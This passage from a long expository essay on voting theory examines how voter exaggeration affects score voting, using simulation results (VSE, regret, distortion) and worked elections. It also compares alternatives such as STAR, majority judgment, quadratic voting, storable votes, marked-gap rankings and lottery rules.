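5. Repeat this for many elections and take the average.

A rule that always elects the best candidate has a regret of 0. Any other figure is hard to interpret, because it depends on the units and the number of voters. The statistician Jameson Quinn uses a percentage instead, called voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE):

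VSE = (U_winner − U_random) / (U_best − U_random)

Here U_winner is the average total utility of the candidates the rule elects, U_best is the average for the best candidates, and U_random is the average for candidates picked at random. VSE is 100% if the rule always elects the best candidate, 0% if it does only as well as picking winners at random, and negative if it does worse.

In the election with 55 and 45 voters, exaggeration changed the winner from B, with a total utility of 755, to A, with 550. A random winner would average 585, so electing A achieves (550 − 585) / (755 − 585), or about −21%, of the possible gain over a random winner. Sincere score voting achieves 100%. Majority voting and the Borda count elect A even when everyone is sincere, so they also get −21%. Exaggeration therefore removes score voting's advantage over those rules here but doesn't make it worse than them. This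 is one constructed election, so it doesn't show how score voting usually performs.

### Smith's and Quinn's simulations

In 1999 and 2000 Smith compared about 30 voting methods under 720 combinations of settings. He varied the number of voters and candidates, the source of the utilities, the mix of honest and strategic voters, and how well voters knew their own interests. Score voting had the lowest regret, or tied for the lowest, in every combination.

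This shows that score voting did well against its rivals, but not that exaggeration does the electorate little harm. Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* gives percentages for millions of simulated five-candidate elections. The table below includes instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

| | Random utilities, 20 voters | Utilities based on two issues, 50 voters |
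|---|---|---|
| Score voting, honest | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Borda count, honest | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Approval voting, honest | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| A Condorcet rule, honest | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| Score or approval voting, strategic | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Instant-runoff voting, honest | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| Single vote, honest | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Borda count, strategic | 53.3% | 51.8% |

When voters exaggerate, score voting drops by about 18 percentage points in both columns, and its regret with random utilities becomes more than six times as large. Even so, strategic score voters do slightly better than honest instant-runoff voters and much better than strategic Borda voters.

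The table also allows a rough breakdown of the 18-point loss. If strategic voters always elected the Condorcet winner, as Laslier's do, their result should be close to the 85% for the honest Condorcet rule. With random utilities, about 12 points of the loss therefore come from ignoring intensity, and the other 6 probably come from strategic voters failing to elect the Condorcet winner. This split is approximate because some elections with random utilities have no Condorcet winner.

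Quinn later built a simulator in which voters belong to clusters with similar views on related issues. In the online discussion *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, Kearns (2017) asked why a Condorcet rule did so much better in this simulator than in Smith's simulations. The first difference Quinn named was that his simulator generated a more realistic range of elections.

Equal Vote, an American group that campaigns for a modified form of score voting, summarises Quinn's results as showing that score voting works best when voters are honest but rewards them for exaggerating. When voters could choose only one candidate, strategy helped a voter 17 times for every time it backfired. Equal Vote says score voting is about five times better on this measure, though still second to last among the rules compared.

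Approval voting, by contrast, gave better results with strategic voters than with honest ones. Quinn (2017) plotted five voting methods, though not plain score voting, for honest, strategic and mixed electorates in *Simplified VSE graph*. Shentrup replied that approval voting did well with strategic voters, slightly better with an even mix and far worse with only honest voters, and suspected an error in the model.

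The difference may come from how each simulation defines an honest approval ballot. In one version of Quinn's simulator, 60% of honest voters approve only their favourite, so their ballots carry no information about their second choices. In Shentrup's table, honest approval voters do better than strategic ones. Strategy harms approval voting in only one of the two simulations, but it harms score voting in both.

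### How often strategy works and how much it costs

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage 2013) measures how often a group of voters could get a result they all prefer by voting insincerely. For score voting, the program finds the sincere winner. Then, for each challenger, it takes the voters who prefer that challenger to the winner and changes their ballots to give the challenger the top grade and everyone else the bottom grade. The election counts as vulnerable if any challenger wins this way.

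He applied this test to ratings of politicians from American election surveys between 1968 and 2008. With three candidates, 59% of elections were vulnerable under score voting and 58% under approval voting, compared with 29% under a single vote and 3% under instant-runoff voting. With six candidates, the figures were 93%, 88%, 70% and 22%. Score and approval voting were among the four most vulnerable of the eight rules he tested.

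In practically every vulnerable score election, voters could elect the challenger simply by giving the challenger the top grade and the sincere winner the bottom one. With three candidates, lowering the winner's grade was enough by itself in 45% of all the elections, and raising the challenger's was enough in 22%.

High vulnerability is compatible with low regret because a group can gain a lot while the electorate loses very little. If A has a total utility of 600 and B has 598, B's supporters may be able to elect B by voting strategically, but the net loss is only 2 units. If groups exploited all of the 59% of elections that were vulnerable, and each success reduced total utility by a tenth of the gap between the best candidate and a random one, VSE would drop by only about 6 points.

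Strategy also tends to work best for candidates who are already popular, and a group would struggle to elect someone whom everyone else hates. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) describes a study of the Borda count by Lu and colleagues that used a model trained on Irish election data. In that study, groups could often change the winner by voting strategically, but this never reduced the other voters' welfare by more than 5%.

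Voters also don't use some opportunities to vote strategically, and opponents may respond to others. In Green-Armytage's test, one side can change its ballots while the other stays sincere, so the test counts elections as manipulable even when retaliation would restore the original winner.

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, measure both sincere results and vulnerability, using 126,637 three-candidate elections constructed from German surveys:

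| | Best candidate wins if everyone is sincere | No group can gain by strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, raw ratings | 100% | 18.1% |
| Score voting, normalised ratings | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Single vote | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| Favourite of one randomly chosen voter | 51.8% | 100% |

The 100% for raw ratings is true by definition, because the program uses the same numbers for utilities and ballots. But many of these voters leave part of the scale unused, as in Darlington's example. In 82% of the elections, some group can gain by stretching its grades. Normalising makes such gains rarer, but the best candidate then wins less often.

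These data suggest that exaggeration could do little harm if everyone were well informed. Condorcet rules elected the best candidate in about 95.2% of the elections, nearly all of which had a Condorcet winner. If strategic score voters elected the Condorcet winner, as Laslier predicts, normalised score voting's success rate would fall only from 95.5% to about 95.2%. The difference is small because the Condorcet winner is usually the candidate with the highest total utility. The two seem to differ more often in Shentrup's simulations, so ignoring intensity does much more harm there.

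A success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An election that misses the best candidate by 2 units counts the same as one that misses by 205.

### How strategic ballots can carry intensity

One strategic ballot shows very little about intensity, but many together can show more. Voters have different beliefs about which ties are likely, so their thresholds for giving a second choice the top grade also differ. A second choice whom people like a lot will pass more of these thresholds than one they barely tolerate.

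In the exaggerated version of the 55/45 election, A beat B by 550 to 450. If 11 of the 55 A supporters give B a 10 instead of a 0, B wins by 560 to 550. A strategic voter with utilities of 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C will give B a 10 if she thinks an A–B tie is less than four times as likely as a B–C tie. If her utility for B were 1, she would do so only if she thought an A–B tie was less than a ninth as likely as a B–C tie. Strong support for B therefore makes it easier for B to win even when every voter is strategic.

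Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, simulated 2,001 voters choosing among three candidates, x, y and z. Each voter had a slightly different impression of the polls and approved a candidate if she expected to gain by doing so. In one setting, voters whose second choice was x placed it in the upper half of their range, while voters whose second choice was y placed it in the lower half. About 87% of the first group approved x, but only about 12% of the second approved y.

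Lehtinen found that approval voting usually elected the candidate with the highest total utility, whether voters were sincere or strategic. In the later paper *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (2023), Wolk, Quinn and Ogren similarly found that using poll information raised voter satisfaction under every rule where it benefited the individual voter, including approval voting.

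The effect depends on voters being somewhat unsure who is ahead. When Lehtinen made them extremely confident in their information, many saw no chance of a tie and approved only their favourite. The results were then about as poor as with a sincere single vote. Lehtinen thinks such confidence is unrealistic, since a typical poll of 1,000 people would leave about 15 times as much uncertainty.

More informative polls can also make the result worse. In one version of Lehtinen's model, voters saw roughly how many people put each candidate first. In another, they saw roughly how many sincere approvals each candidate had, which better reflects strength of support, but the best candidate won less often. Supporters of y realised that y had little chance, so nearly all of them approved their second choice, however little they liked him. The problem largely disappeared when Lehtinen assumed that voters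 would approve a second choice only if he was at least 20% of the way up their range.

Laslier's strategic voters lose the effect for a similar reason, because they all agree on who is first and who is second.

Lehtinen's simulations also don't cover score voting itself. His results for strategic voters should carry over, since strategic score ballots are equivalent to approval ballots, but his comparison with sincere voters does not. Sincere approval ballots already leave out most of the information about intensity, so little more is lost when voters are strategic. Sincere score ballots contain detailed grades, which are lost when voters exaggerate. Lehtinen therefore gives good reason to think that exaggerated score ballots can still produce decent results, but he doesn't show that exaggeration does no harm.

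A majoritarian may not welcome the effect. When votes reflected preference intensity, Lehtinen's voters elected the Condorcet winner less often. He argues that the candidate with the highest total utility should win in such cases, but that argument depends on the same disputed question of what an election should add up.

### When only one camp exaggerates

Exaggeration by one side can do more harm than exaggeration by everyone. Suppose 60 voters honestly rate A at 7 and B at 5, and 40 rate A at 5 and B at 7. All 100 voters save the ends of the scale for an ideal candidate and a terrible one, neither of whom is running.

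| | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 620 | 580 | A |
| Only the 40 exaggerate | 420 | 700 | B |
| Everyone exaggerates | 600 | 400 | A |

When only the 40 exaggerate, they gain 80 units in total and the other 60 lose 120. If the 60 also exaggerate, they restore the better result. Ianovski and colleagues describe a similar finding by Chen and Yang about American primaries in which supporters of the other party can vote. The result was worst when only those supporters voted strategically and best when everyone did.

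Retaliation can't always restore the better result. In the 55/45 election, the 45 can't save B once 43 of the A supporters exaggerate.

Quinn's simulator includes elections where the runner-up's supporters vote strategically and the leader's vote honestly. He thinks purely one-sided strategy is unlikely, because the leader's supporters would notice and respond. But it still matters, because the runner-up's supporters are more likely to try strategy if they think it could work.

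Wolk and colleagues estimate how much a camp's members stand to gain from voting strategically. They change the camp's ballots one at a time, starting with the voters who would benefit most, until the winner changes. They then measure the last voter's gain as a share of the gap between her favourite and an average candidate, counting it as zero if the winner never changes. Under approval voting, voters who set their approval cutoff between the two front-runners gained about 10% on average. With a single vote, those who abandoned a favourite for a stronger candidate gained about 14%. The paper lists no strategy for plain score voting, but the approval figure is a reasonable guide to the incentive once voters use only top and bottom grades.

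Supporters of score voting reply that a sincere voter gives up very little. In *Sincere Score Voting is a good strategy*, Shentrup (2017) quotes an estimate that a sincere, normalised ballot is about 91% as effective as a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and at least 80% as effective with five. Shentrup adds that a sincere ballot works better on average than giving points only to a favourite. A voter who can't tell which candidates are ahead may therefore do well to grade sincerely.

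This is a good argument for an individual voter, who almost never decides the result. It's weaker for a camp, because the average loss over possible contests can be small even when the loss in the one that matters is large. A sincere ballot that scores A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0 has full weight between A and C and 80% of full weight between B and C, but only 20% between A and B. If the real contest is between A and B, a camp casting these ballots has a fifth of the influence it could have. The French voters who gave nobody the top grade would lose more than the estimate, which is for voters who use the full scale.

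### The worst case

Some researchers study a voting rule's worst possible result rather than its average one. They define a rule's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's. In the 55/45 election with exaggeration, this ratio is 755 to 550, or about 1.37, so score voting with strategic voters has a distortion of at least 1.37.

It can be much higher. Suppose three groups have these utilities:

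| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 voters | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Each of 49 voters | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of 48 voters | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total utility | 127 | 505 | 480 |

B wins if everyone is sincere. But suppose everyone expects A to come first and B second. The 48 voters who like C best give both C and A a 10 to keep B out, and the 49 who like B best give points only to B. A wins with 510 points to B's 490 and C's 480, so the voters' expectations were right. Yet 97 of the 100 voters think A is nearly as bad as their worst candidate, and B's total utility is about four times A's.

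The ratio grows without limit as the two large groups get bigger and like A less. If all ballots recorded true utilities, the best candidate would always win and the distortion would be 1.

A high distortion shows that a rule can fail badly, but not that it often does. The example above needs two large camps that detest each other's candidate and agree that A is only slightly better. A simulation that drew every utility independently would rarely produce such an electorate. VSE describes typical performance if the simulated voters are realistic, while distortion is more useful to someone who wants a guarantee without predicting what voters will be like.

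Distortion also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 5 to every utility in the 55/45 election lowers the ratio from 1.37 to 1.20 without changing anyone's preferences. VSE stays at −21% because the added points cancel out. To limit worst-case distortion, researchers have to restrict the possible utilities, for example by basing them on distances between voters and candidates.

### What the simulations assume

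Even with two candidates, researchers disagree about how good a simple majority vote is. The economist Robert Weber, who introduced an early version of VSE in the 1970s, gave majority voting 81.6% in a large electorate with random utilities. Samuel Merrill, who developed the measure in the 1980s, gave it 100%. The gap comes entirely from how they compared voters. Merrill rescaled every voter's utilities to the same range before looking for the best candidate, so with two candidates the majority's choice was always best.

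Lehtinen tested how much the scale of voters' utilities matters for strategic approval voting by stretching some groups' utilities and shrinking others'. The success rates changed, but strategic voting still gave fairly good results. Green-Armytage and colleagues use real people's ratings of politicians, which makes their voters more realistic, but they acknowledge that they don't know how comparable one person's ratings are with another's.

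Assumptions about polls and strategy may matter even more for score voting. *A Satisficing Voter Model*, a personal project with strategies adapted from Quinn's, finds that score and approval voting appear close to optimal when everyone is strategic, compared with 79% in Shentrup's table. Its author warns that the adaptation may contain mistakes. Still, a large difference is plausible if voters in one model can identify the strongest candidates and voters in the other often exaggerate about the wrong ones.

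Interests may also influence which results get attention. Smith and Shentrup promote score voting, and Wolk runs Equal Vote. Wolk and colleagues disclose this, say that Quinn's early models came before serious campaigning for their preferred rule, and publish their code. These interests are a reason to give more weight to findings that also appear in simulations by people who don't favour a particular rule, though they don't make the advocates' assumptions wrong.

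Averages can hide the elections where the choice of rule matters most. In almost half of Quinn's simulated elections, the Condorcet winner also had the most first-choice votes, so any reasonable rule should have found a good winner. VSE also gives more weight to elections with more at stake, because it divides one average by another. In 2025, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit proposed calculating a percentage for each election and then averaging the percentages, which gives every election equal weight.

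None of these measures accounts for how a voting rule affects who stands for office or how candidates campaign. Advice from parties, for instance, could make exaggeration more one-sided than in a simulation that picks strategic voters at random.

*The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026) reviews this research and finds no consensus on how vulnerable different rules are, because the answers depend on each study's assumptions. Laiho argues that anyone who cites vulnerability against a rule should say what harm strategic voting does and show that their measure captures it. For score voting, one such harm is the loss of information about intensity, which regret doesn't measure directly.

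## Voting rules designed to limit exaggeration

Under score voting, a voter can push two candidates' totals further apart without penalty. Designers of voting rules have tried to change this by counting the same grades differently, charging voters for strong opinions, asking for less detailed information, and choosing the winner partly by lot. The 55/45 election is a useful test of these rules because B has the highest total utility but loses once enough of A's supporters exaggerate.

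### STAR voting

STAR (Score Then Automatic Runoff) is the modified form of score voting that Equal Vote campaigns for. Voters grade each candidate from 0 to 5. The two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and each ballot then counts as one full vote for whichever finalist the voter graded higher. Wolk and colleagues date the rule to 2014 and say that its designers chose six grades after simulations in which longer scales added little.

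STAR's runoff gives voters a reason to grade two candidates differently when they prefer one to the other. Under score voting, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C loses very little by lowering B to 0 if C has no chance. Under STAR, giving both B and C a 0 would leave her without a vote in the runoff if those two became the finalists. She can avoid this by lowering B to 1 instead, so the pressure to exaggerate remains.

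Under STAR, with the sincere 55/45 ballots, B and A reach the final with 755 and 550 points, and A wins it by 55 votes to 45. B's supporters cannot change this. They can give C at most 450 points, so A always reaches the final, where it beats either opponent. The result is stable, but score voting produces the same one when everyone exaggerates. STAR uses intensity to choose the finalists but not to choose between them, so with only two candidates it is majority rule.

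Exaggeration can still pay when it changes who reaches the final. Suppose these are the sincere ballots:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 45 voters | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Each of 15 voters | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Each of 40 voters | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 240 | 250 | 200 |

B beats A in the final by 55 to 45. But if 26 of the 45 A supporters lower B from 3 to 1, B falls to 198 points, C takes B's place in the final, and A beats C by 60 to 40. These 26 voters still score the candidates in their true order of preference, so they give up no influence in any runoff. Under plain score voting, four of them could have elected A by lowering B to 0. The runoff makes this tactic much harder here but doesn't rule it out. The 40 voters who prefer C to A could block it by giving B a 4.

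The runoff also means that a party can gain by nominating a second candidate. Suppose B's party in the 55/45 election adds a slightly less popular candidate, whom the 55 grade 7 and the 45 grade 6. The newcomer gets 655 points, which knocks A out of the final, and B wins. To prevent this, 18 of A's supporters would have to lower the newcomer's grade from 7 to 1, so the rule would again depend on voters exaggerating.

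In their simulations, Wolk and colleagues found that the best strategy under STAR was to raise grades while keeping candidates in their honest order. This gained a voter about 2%, compared with about 10% for the best strategy under approval voting. Voting only for a favourite, or grading a disliked front-runner below someone worse, left the voter worse off on average. Adding a runoff to approval voting cut the gain from strategy from 10% to 3%, which suggests that the runoff accounts for most of STAR's resistance to strategy.

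A voting rule also affects which voters candidates try to please. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, simulated elections in which one block of voters came to like a candidate slightly more or less, and counted how often this changed whether the candidate won. Under STAR and Condorcet rules, candidates' incentives to appeal to voters were spread most evenly across the electorate. Strategic voting narrowed the differences between rules. Ogren is one of Wolk's co-authors, so the study is not an independent check on their work.

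There is little evidence from real elections. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) converts the ranked ballots from that congressional election into possible STAR ballots. Instant-runoff voting had elected Mary Peltola, although Nick Begich would have beaten each of his rivals head to head. Even if every voter had given their second choice only one star, Begich would still have reached the runoff and beaten Peltola, who would have had the highest total score. This assumes that voters would have put the candidates in the same order on a STAR ballot.

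Eugene, Oregon, could have provided a better test. Under a 2024 proposal, the city would have used STAR to elect its mayor, council and utility board from 2026, according to KLCC's *Eugene voters reject STAR Voting proposal* (2024). Voters rejected it, with 12,650 in favour and 24,501 against in the count published in the Daily Emerald's *2024 Oregon primary election results city of Eugene and Lane County* (2024).

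### Majority judgment

Majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki published in 2007, keeps the graded ballot but replaces the total with the median. Voters usually give each candidate one of five to eight verbal grades, such as "excellent" or "poor". Officials line up each candidate's grades from lowest to highest and take the middle one, or the lower of the two middle ones if the number of voters is even. The candidate with the highest median wins, and a further rule breaks ties.

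If the grades are numbers instead of words, the medians in the 55/45 election are 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, so A wins. B's supporters can't change this result. They already give A the lowest grade, and if they raise B from 7 to 10, B's median stays at 8 because the other 55 voters still give B an 8.

When candidates are ranked by median grade, raising a grade that is already above a candidate's median has no effect, but this removes the incentive to exaggerate only for some voters. A voter who prefers B to A has no reason to exaggerate if she already grades B above B's median and A below A's. If she grades both above their medians, she can help B by lowering A's grade below A's median, and if she grades both below, she can help by raising B's grade above B's median.

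Darlington counts these voters in his simulated election with 999 voters. Of the 448 who prefer B, 198 grade both candidates above their medians and 170 grade both below. The remaining 80 have nothing to gain from exaggerating. B wins if 14 voters exaggerate, compared with nine under score voting, and using a six-grade scale makes no difference. In other simulations, with voters and candidates placed at random, about 40% of voters grade both candidates on the same side of the medians. The share approaches 99% when the candidates are very close together, which is when voters have the least at stake.

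Using medians therefore helps only a little in this example. As with score voting, the example depends on sincere voters leaving much of the scale unused. Darlington also suspects that voters would exaggerate even when doing so could not change the winner, because newspapers would publish the full spread of grades and an impressive victory helps a politician govern. Nobody has tested this prediction in a binding election, and Darlington himself favours a Condorcet rule.

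The median also discards a great deal of information. In this election, 98 of 99 voters prefer A:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 49 voters | 10 | 7 |
| One voter | 5 | 6 |
| Each of 49 voters | 4 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 691 | 349 |

B wins under majority judgment. Darlington gives a similar example to show that the rule can override an almost unanimous preference. Score voting can do this too, but only when the minority grades the candidates very far apart. Here the one voter who prefers B grades them one point apart, while everyone else grades them three or four points apart, so B's victory goes against both majority opinion and preference intensity.

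A voter can make her favourite lose by voting. In another of Darlington's examples, four voters have graded A at 1, 2, 5 and 6, and B at 1, 3, 4 and 6. B leads with a median of 3 to A's 2. A fifth voter, who prefers B, then gives A a 5 and B a 6. This raises A's median to 5 and B's to 4, so A wins. Such a reversal requires a wide gap between neighbouring grades, like A's 2 and 5, which is more likely in a committee than in a national election.

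### Cumulative and storable votes

Another approach is to require voters to give something up to express strong support. Cumulative voting does this by limiting each voter's points. In a single election it is strategically equivalent to a single vote, but it works better when voters can divide their points between several decisions.

Take the earlier three voters, two of whom gain 10 units if A beats B while the third loses 100. Now add a second decision, between X and Y:

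| | Gain if A beats B | Gain if X beats Y |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Voter 3 | −100 | −5 |

With one vote per decision, A and X both win by 2 to 1. If each person instead has two votes and casts both on the decision where she has most at stake, B wins the first decision by 2 to 0 and X wins the second by 4 to 0. The electorate avoids the net loss of 80 units from electing A, a loss that range normalisation could not prevent.

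The economist Alessandra Casella developed a voting rule called storable votes, in which voters face a series of decisions and can save votes for later ones. If a vote is equally likely to change the outcome of each decision, a voter should use a saved vote now only if she has more at stake than she expects to have later, so using it is some evidence that she cares about the current decision.

The votes are rather coarse evidence of how much a voter cares. A second vote on the same decision is worth about as much as the first, so a voter who cares slightly more about X than about A puts all her votes on X. Voter 1 would do the same if X were worth 11 units to her instead of 50. She also has to guess which decisions will be close and, with storable votes, which decisions will come up later. A chair who hints at a momentous vote next month can persuade opponents to save their votes today.

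Voters 1 and 2 can also coordinate. If they know that voter 3 has put both votes on B, voter 1 can put two votes on A while voter 2 puts one on A and one on X. A then wins 3 to 2 and X wins 1 to 0, so voter 3 loses both decisions again.

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) study how far information about voters' stakes can limit distortion, the worst-case loss of total utility. Distortion can be bounded when voters' influence is proportional to their stakes, and even a rough estimate of the stakes gives much of the benefit. When nobody knows the stakes, the paper offers a proof of concept that ties several elections together so that people's behaviour reveals their stakes. Equal vote budgets alone can't make influence proportional to stakes, because a voter with a great deal at stake in every decision gets no more votes than one who cares mildly about them all.

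### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others proposed in the 2010s, makes each extra vote cost more than the last. On a yes/no question, a voter pays c·v² for v votes. If c is $1, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

Suppose she gains u, measured in money, if her side wins, and believes that each vote she buys has a chance p of changing the result. Her expected profit is

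p·u·v − c·v²

The benefit of one more vote is always p·u, while its cost, 2·c·v, rises with the number she has already bought. She should stop when the two are equal:

v = p·u / (2c)

If everyone has the same p, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to u, so the side with more total utility, measured in money, gets more votes. A voter acting alone no longer gains by exaggerating, because any further vote would cost her more than it was worth to her.

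The number of votes a voter buys is proportional to the strength of her preference, u, only if the cost rises with the square of the number of votes. If v votes cost c·vᵏ, the number she buys is proportional to u raised to the power 1/(k − 1), which equals 1 only when k = 2. As k gets larger, that power approaches 0, so everyone buys about the same number of votes and the result approaches majority rule. As k falls towards 1, the people with the strongest preferences outweigh everyone else.

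For the choice between A and B in the 55/45 election, quadratic voting elects B, unlike STAR and majority judgment. Each of the 55 who prefer A has 2 units at stake, and each of the 45 who prefer B has 7, so B's side buys 315 votes for every 110 that A's side buys. Of the rules considered so far, quadratic voting reflects preference intensity most faithfully, but it relies on several strong assumptions.

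One assumption is that all voters share the same p, the perceived chance that a vote will matter. If A's supporters think a vote is three times as likely to matter as B's supporters do, they buy 330 votes for every 315 that B's supporters buy, and A wins. Polls, campaign messages and optimism could all produce such a difference. The votes measure p multiplied by u, the strength of the voter's preference, and the ballot doesn't separate the two.

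In a large electorate, p is also tiny. If a voter has $1,000 at stake and each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, her expected benefit per vote is a tenth of a cent. If c is one cent, she should buy a twentieth of a vote. Even a slight pleasure in supporting her side would outweigh that benefit, so the totals might mostly measure how much people enjoy voting.

Charging money for votes also makes the rule measure willingness to pay, because a rich person and a poor person with equally strong feelings will pay different amounts. Organisers can avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of credits that are worthless outside the vote. A voter then chooses her votes on several issues to maximise Σ pₖ·uₖ·vₖ, subject to Σ vₖ² not exceeding her budget, where k now numbers the issues. She does best by making each vₖ proportional to pₖ·uₖ. With 100 credits, two equally close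 issues and stakes of 3 and 4 units, she casts 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, using 36 + 64 = 100 credits.

Someone with stakes of 30 and 40 also casts 6 and 8. The budget therefore rescales people's preferences much as range and variance normalisation do, and the totals again can't show that one person has ten times as much at stake as another. With a single yes/no issue, everyone spends the whole budget on it and the result is majority rule. Credits reveal much more than storable votes do about the relative strength of a voter's own preferences, but they don't provide a unit for comparing preference strength between people.

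Collusion is a more serious threat than exaggeration by individuals. Ten votes cost one person 100c, but ten people can buy one each for a total of 10c, so a voter gains by paying friends to vote on her behalf or by registering under false names. If the members of a group agree to count one another's gains as their own, each will buy more votes in proportion to the group's size. In the choice between A and B, 11 of the 55 A supporters could change the result this way, whereas score voting with raw grades required 26 exaggerators on A's side against sincere opponents. Each of the 11 would buy 22 votes for every 2 she would have bought alone, which brings A's side to 242 + 88 = 330.

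Researchers have also used quadratic ballots as survey questions. In *"I Can Show What I Really Like."* (2021), Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised online experiments comparing quadratic ballots with ordinary rating scales. When people had enough credits, their quadratic answers matched their choices in tasks with real consequences better than rating-scale answers did. This is encouraging for measurement, since a budget makes people weigh issues against each other. But a survey doesn't pick a winner, so it can't show how well the ballots would measure preferences if parties told their supporters how to spend the credits.

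### Rankings with marked gaps

Voters may be able to rank the options and mark large gaps in the ranking instead of reporting numbers. This idea comes from *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, by Kahng, Latifian and Shah. In their example, a vegetarian student ranks four restaurants and marks the gap between the second and the third, because only the first two serve much that she can eat. Formally, a mark between two neighbours in the ranking means that the lower one's utility is at most α times the higher one's, where α is between 0 and 1.

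If α is one half, sincere voters in the 55/45 election would write A > B >> C and C > B >> A. These ballots show that everybody considers B close to their favourite, which plain rankings would not show. A mark has no size to inflate, but a voter can still put it in the wrong place. If officials used the marks to help B, A's supporters would have a reason to write A >> B > C.

Kahng and colleagues distinguish between voluntary and compulsory marking. Voluntary marks can't improve a rule's worst-case guarantee, because in the worst case nobody uses them. But for a fixed α below 1, ignoring the marks that voters do make can multiply the worst-case distortion by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates, m, if the rule doesn't use chance. If the rule uses lotteries, the factor grows like √m.

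If everyone marks every large gap, unmarked gaps are informative too, because they must be small. For rules without lotteries, the best possible distortion from plain rankings grows like m². Kahng and colleagues prove that compulsory marking can't bring this below m^(5/4), even with the most favourable α, and leave open how close a rule can get. The difference would matter in a crowded race, since multiplying the number of candidates by 16 multiplies m² by 256 but m^(5/4) by only 32. For rules with lotteries, compulsory marking doesn't improve the growth rate.

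*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* applies the same ballot to a model in which voters and candidates have positions in a space and voters prefer closer candidates. A mark means that the preferred candidate is at most α times as far away as the next. With plain rankings, the best guarantee is a distortion of 3, meaning that the winner's total distance from the voters is never more than three times the smallest possible. If marks are voluntary, the best guarantee is still 3. If they are compulsory and accurate, the paper's rule guarantees a distortion well below 3 when every voter's first large gap comes near the top of her ranking.

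The paper also proves a limit on what compulsory marks can achieve. No rule without lotteries can guarantee a distortion below

1 + 2 · max(α, (1 − αʰ) / (1 + αʰ))

where h is half the number of candidates, rounded down. With three candidates and the most favourable α, about 0.41, this is 1.83. With 25 candidates it is about 2.65, so the possible improvement shrinks as the field grows. The paper argues that real voters tend to have a few candidates they like and many they don't, which would put the first large gap near the top.

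These guarantees all assume that voters mark their gaps honestly, and Kahng and colleagues leave strategic voting for future work. The improvements depend on compulsory marking, which officials could not enforce because they can't see voters' utilities. They could not distinguish a voter who leaves out a mark to help her favourite from one who has no strong preference.

### Choosing the winner partly by lot

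A lottery can make honest voting a voter's best strategy. The simplest version draws one ballot at random and elects the candidate named on it. Voters have no reason to name anyone other than their favourite, but the rule uses only first choices.

A more informative lottery, due to Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz, also draws one ballot. It is designed for three candidates. Suppose the chosen voter's favourite has a grade of 1, her least favourite 0 and the middle candidate a. The lottery then elects them with these probabilities:

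- Her favourite: (4 − a²) / 6
- The middle candidate: (1 + 2a) / 6
- Her least favourite: (1 − a)² / 6

If her true utility for the middle candidate is m, her expected utility is (4 − a²)/6 + m·(1 + 2a)/6, which is highest when a = m. Raising the grade a improves the middle candidate's chance of winning but reduces her favourite's chance by an amount that grows with the square of a. This loss discourages exaggeration, as paying money does in quadratic voting.

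Suppose an A supporter has utilities of 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. If the draw picks her honest ballot, A wins with probability 56%, B with 43.3% and C with 0.7%, so her expected utility is about 9.1. If she exaggerates by grading B at 0, her expected utility falls to 8. For the whole 55/45 electorate, honest ballots give B a 42% chance of winning, A 31%, and C, the candidate with the lowest total utility, 27%. The expected total utility is about 609, which is higher than the 550 that strategic score voting produces by electing A but well below the 755 from electing B.

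In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) study how close a voting rule can get to the total utility of sincere score voting if voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each voter has a utility of 1 for her favourite candidate and 0 for her least favourite, gives no two candidates the same utility, and maximises her expected utility. A rule's welfare ratio is the lowest value, across all possible elections, of the expected total utility it produces divided by the total utility of the best candidate.

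For three candidates and many voters, they found:

| | Best guaranteed welfare ratio |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.333 |
| Favourite of one random voter | about 0.5 |
| Best honest rule using one random voter's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best honest rule using rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best honest rule using one random voter's grades | above 0.660 |

The last row comes from mixing Feige and Tennenholtz's lottery with the random favourite. Grades are therefore of some use to an honest rule, since a single graded ballot can guarantee more than all the rankings together. But the gain is small, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that no honest rule of any kind can guarantee 94% of the best total.

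The guarantees get much worse as the number of candidates, m, grows. One of their rules picks a candidate at random three-quarters of the time. Otherwise it picks a random voter and then a random candidate from the top √m (rounded down) of her ranking. This rule guarantees a ratio of at least 0.37·m^(−3/4). Always picking a candidate at random guarantees 1/m, so the rule's guarantee is better only when there are at least 54 candidates.

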